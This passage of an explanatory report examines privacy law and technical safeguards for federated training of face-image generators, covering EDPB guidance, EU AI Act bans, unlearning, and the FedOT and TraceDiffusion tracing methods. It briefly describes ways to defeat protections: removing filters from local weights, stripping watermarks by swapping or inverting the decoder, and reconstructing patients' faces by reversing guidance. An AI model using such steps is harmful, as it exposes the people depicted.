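Some models cannot be anonymous because their purpose is to reproduce personal data. The EDPB's example is a generator fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate that person's voice. The same reasoning should apply to a DreamBooth model or a LoRA adapter trained to depict one person's face.

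For other models, regulators should look at the training data, the privacy measures, the documentation and who has access. A model available only to a clinic's employees may need less testing than one that anyone can download. The tests should cover attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction, but a model that passes has only been shown to resist the attacks tested. The EDPB also suggests documenting the ratio of training data to model parameters. The CelebA run of de Goede and colleagues had about 91 parameters per photograph, while a rank-1 LoRA adapter trained on five portraits has about 77,000. The adapter therefore has far more room to memorise its training images, although the ratio does not prove that it has done so.

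Whether the model contains personal data also matters if a client had no right to use its photographs. If it does, anyone who deploys the model should first check whether its developers obtained the training data lawfully. In a federated project, the other clients cannot see the photographs, so they have to rely on written records. The EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect the later use of a model that the developers have made truly anonymous.

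### Proposed changes to EU law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Digital Policy Alert's *Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus Regulation* lists among them a new definition of personal data and exemptions for certain biometric data and for data used by AI. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the exception for AI, which would allow the processing of sensitive data that end up in training sets. Developers would have to take measures to prevent the data from being retained, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data*. They would have difficulty meeting that condition if their generator memorised patients' portraits.

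The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states decided to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. The member states still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing rules continue to apply.

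The most controversial part of the proposal would let companies rely on a legitimate interest when they use personal data for AI. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in its article *AI* that this would make nearly all such use lawful without consent, even for people who were never the company's customers. The Council's text refers to the existing right to object, which noyb considers no real safeguard. If the change becomes law, companies will more easily justify training on a central collection of photographs, so they will have less legal reason to choose federated learning.

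### Who agrees when a phone holds other people's faces

The owner of a phone can consent to the use of their own selfies but generally not to the use of a friend's face. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so people can keep and sort photographs of their friends. The exemption does not cover a company that uses those photographs to train its generator.

A company can be responsible for photographs it never sees. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the EU's highest court held that a religious community could share responsibility for notes its members took during door-to-door preaching, even if it had no access to them. A company that decides which data phones train on, and why, is in a similar position.

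If the company relies on a legitimate interest instead of consent, it has to weigh that interest against the rights of the people in the photographs. The EDPB says that these people's reasonable expectations matter, and that relevant factors include whether they have any relationship with the company and know that their data are online. A wedding guest is unlikely to expect a photograph on someone else's phone to train a commercial image generator. The company also has no practical way to inform the guest, because it doesn't know who the guest is or that the photograph exists.

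Phones could use only pictures of their owners, but finding these automatically requires face recognition, and the phone would have to scan friends' faces to exclude them. Asking users to select the photographs by hand avoids this, though users can make mistakes or ignore the instructions. Illinois law gives limited protection to people in other users' photographs. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who did not use Facebook sued over its scans of his face in friends' photographs. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because Facebook could not use those scans to identify him.

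### Withdrawing photographs after training

Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time. Withdrawal does not make earlier training unlawful, but the client must stop using the photographs and must usually delete them if it has no other legal basis for keeping them. Hogan Lovells' *AI and federated learning* counts it as an advantage that a patient's withdrawal affects only the local site. That is true of the photographs, but they have already influenced the model at every site that received it.

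The two-clinic example shows why this influence is hard to remove. Clinic A trained a weight from 0.40 to 0.48, clinic B trained it to 0.24, and the weighted average was 0.42. If clinic B withdrew immediately, the server could replace 0.42 with clinic A's 0.48, if it had kept that value. But in the next round clinic A starts from 0.42, so its update now depends on clinic B's photographs, and subtracting clinic B's old update no longer removes all of that influence. With secure aggregation, the server never has the separate values.

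| Way to remove the photographs' influence | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Train again without the photographs | complete removal | repeats the whole run, which took over 37 hours for small CelebA faces, and needs the other clients to return |
| Go back to a version saved before the person joined | complete removal | loses everything learned since then |
| Adjust the finished model to forget the person | partial removal | hard to prove that it worked |
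| Delete the client's separate adapter or expert model | complete removal if nobody has merged or copied it | a separate model exposes that client's faces more |

Whether the law requires removing a person's data from a trained model depends largely on whether the model is anonymous. An anonymous model contains no personal data to delete, but if someone can still extract the person's face, the right to erasure may extend to the model. Strong differential privacy for each person would support the claim that the model is anonymous, but the guarantees in most CelebA studies cover only single photographs.

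In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' photographs. Everalbum held its models centrally, but a federated model may also be on every client's device, and nobody can reliably recall copies that people have downloaded.

### Deceptive and sexual images of real people

A generator trained with every privacy protection can still produce images of people who never agreed to be depicted. Someone who has the model can fine-tune it on a few photographs of a colleague and produce a fake picture of that colleague at a political rally or in a sexual situation. A person who agrees to let a model train on their photograph has also not agreed to every picture the model could make.

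EU law has banned some of these uses since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities made without that person's explicit consent, according to the text quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers need adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, before they place a system on the EU market, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

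These safeguards are hard to enforce when the generator runs on a user's own device. The provider cannot see what users create, and a user who has the weights can remove a filter. The AI Act's duties for users also do not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, so cases against private individuals would usually rely on other laws.

The ban does not cover deceptive images that are not sexual. Jarovsky reports that since 2 December, providers whose generators were on the EU market before August 2026 have had to mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. Denmark is going further with rules against deepfakes made without consent. In *Denmark moves to give people legal control over deepfake likenesses*, McConvey (2026) describes these rules as part of a wider movement to protect people's faces and voices.

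### Harder audits and fewer central collections

In a federated system, the server operator receives model updates rather than photographs, so it can't see whether a client is training on secretly taken pictures of a former partner or on abuse material. The weight-based classifier of Africa and colleagues can flag some suspicious adapters without generating images, but it has to examine each client's adapter separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

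Private set intersection, a cryptographic method that the EDPS paper mentions, finds the items that two collections have in common without revealing the rest. A client could use it with a child-protection organisation to check for known abuse images, and clients could use it with each other to find duplicates. Exact matching would miss a resized or edited copy, and no such comparison can show whether the people in an unknown photograph agreed to its use.

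Central training allows better audits, but it requires collecting face images in one place, which people have reason to fear. A breach of a central database could expose the patients of every clinic, while a thief who breaks into one clinic gets only that clinic's portraits. A company that holds photographs may also find new uses for them, which it could not do if it had never collected them. *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, September 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Meta extracted biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photographs for a recognition system. The allegation is unproven.

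Keeping images local has the greatest advantage for clinics that would otherwise have to create a shared database. The advantage is smaller for phones whose photographs are already backed up to the cloud of the company training the generator. Local training also lets the company run code on private photographs. Unless users or independent auditors can check that code, the company could later use this access to compute face-recognition vectors instead of training a generator.

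### Tracing a leaked model with FedOT

Every client in ordinary federated training receives the shared model, and any of them could leak it. *FedOT* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives each client a slightly different copy of a latent diffusion model. The server hides a string of bits in each copy's decoder, which turns the compressed image into pixels, so every picture made with that copy carries those bits as an invisible watermark. The first r bits are the same for all clients and show that the picture came from the group's model, while the remaining bits identify the client.

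To investigate a picture, the server extracts the watermark and checks whether enough of the first r bits are correct. If so, it compares the remaining bits with each client's and names the client with the closest match. Suppose r is 16 and the server accepts at least 14 correct bits, to allow for damage from editing or compression. An unrelated picture with random bits would pass with a probability of 137/65,536, or about 1 in 480. Requiring all 16 bits lowers this to 1 in 65,536 but misses more of the watermarked pictures that have been damaged.

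A thief could remove the watermark by swapping in the public decoder of Stable Diffusion. To prevent this, before federated training starts, FedOT changes how the model represents images. It trains the encoder so that the public decoder would turn each image's representation into a colour negative, and trains a new decoder to turn the same representation into the normal picture. The clients then train the diffusion network on these changed representations, so it no longer fits the public decoder. Cheng and colleagues report that swapping the decoder severely degrades the pictures, and that using negatives worked better than shifting or mirroring the values in the representation. They also report that tracing remained reliable after attempts to remove the watermark by editing the pictures or the model.

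If the public decoder in the negative version produces something close to a colour negative, a thief may be able to reverse the colours and get a usable picture without the watermark. FedOT depends on a trusted server. The server creates all the watermarks, so a dishonest operator could make a leak appear to come from an innocent client. Clients also upload some generated pictures during training, which could reveal faces. The watermark identifies only the copy that leaked, so it cannot show whether the client sold the model or a hacker stole it.

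### Linking generated faces to training photographs with TraceDiffusion

Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDiffusion*, trace generated images back to training photographs instead of tracing leaked models. Each generated face starts from one named photograph, and the system checks that the result no longer shows the same person. It uses two diffusion models, one guided by attributes such as hair colour and the other by the person's identity. It runs the identity model backwards to convert the photograph into starting noise, then generates a new face with

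prediction = attributes + w · (attributes − identity)

Here "attributes" and "identity" are the two models' noise predictions. With w = 1, the formula keeps the attributes but pushes the picture away from the original person. FineXtract uses a similar formula to push pictures towards the training images.

The models generated the new faces from training photographs in CelebA. When the identity model reconstructed the photographs, 96.9% of the results matched the original person, but only 1.3% did after guidance. Dombrowski and colleagues also compared the faces with every other training identity to see whether guidance had moved them towards someone else in the training data. They found matches for 5.6% of the generated faces, almost the same as the 5.4% for real people who were not in the training data. For chest X-rays, matches with the original patient fell from 95.0% to 0.1%.

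Starting from a real photograph lowered the AUC of a classifier trained on the generated faces by only 0.12 percentage points. The drop was 3.78 points for chest X-rays, where identity and chronic disease are harder to separate. Generating an image also took about twice as long.

At a match rate of 1.3%, about 130 of every 10,000 generated faces would still be recognisable unless the clinic discarded them. The results also depend on how well the matching networks recognise people. In a federated system, no single party has all the training photographs to compare the faces with.

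If a patient withdrew consent, the clinic could use the record linking each face to its source to find and delete the pictures based on that patient's portrait. But the record is itself sensitive, and deleting the pictures would not remove the portrait's influence from the two models. The clinic would also have to keep the identity model private, because someone who obtained it and the starting data could recreate the patients' faces by setting w to −1, which turns off the attribute model and reproduces the original person.
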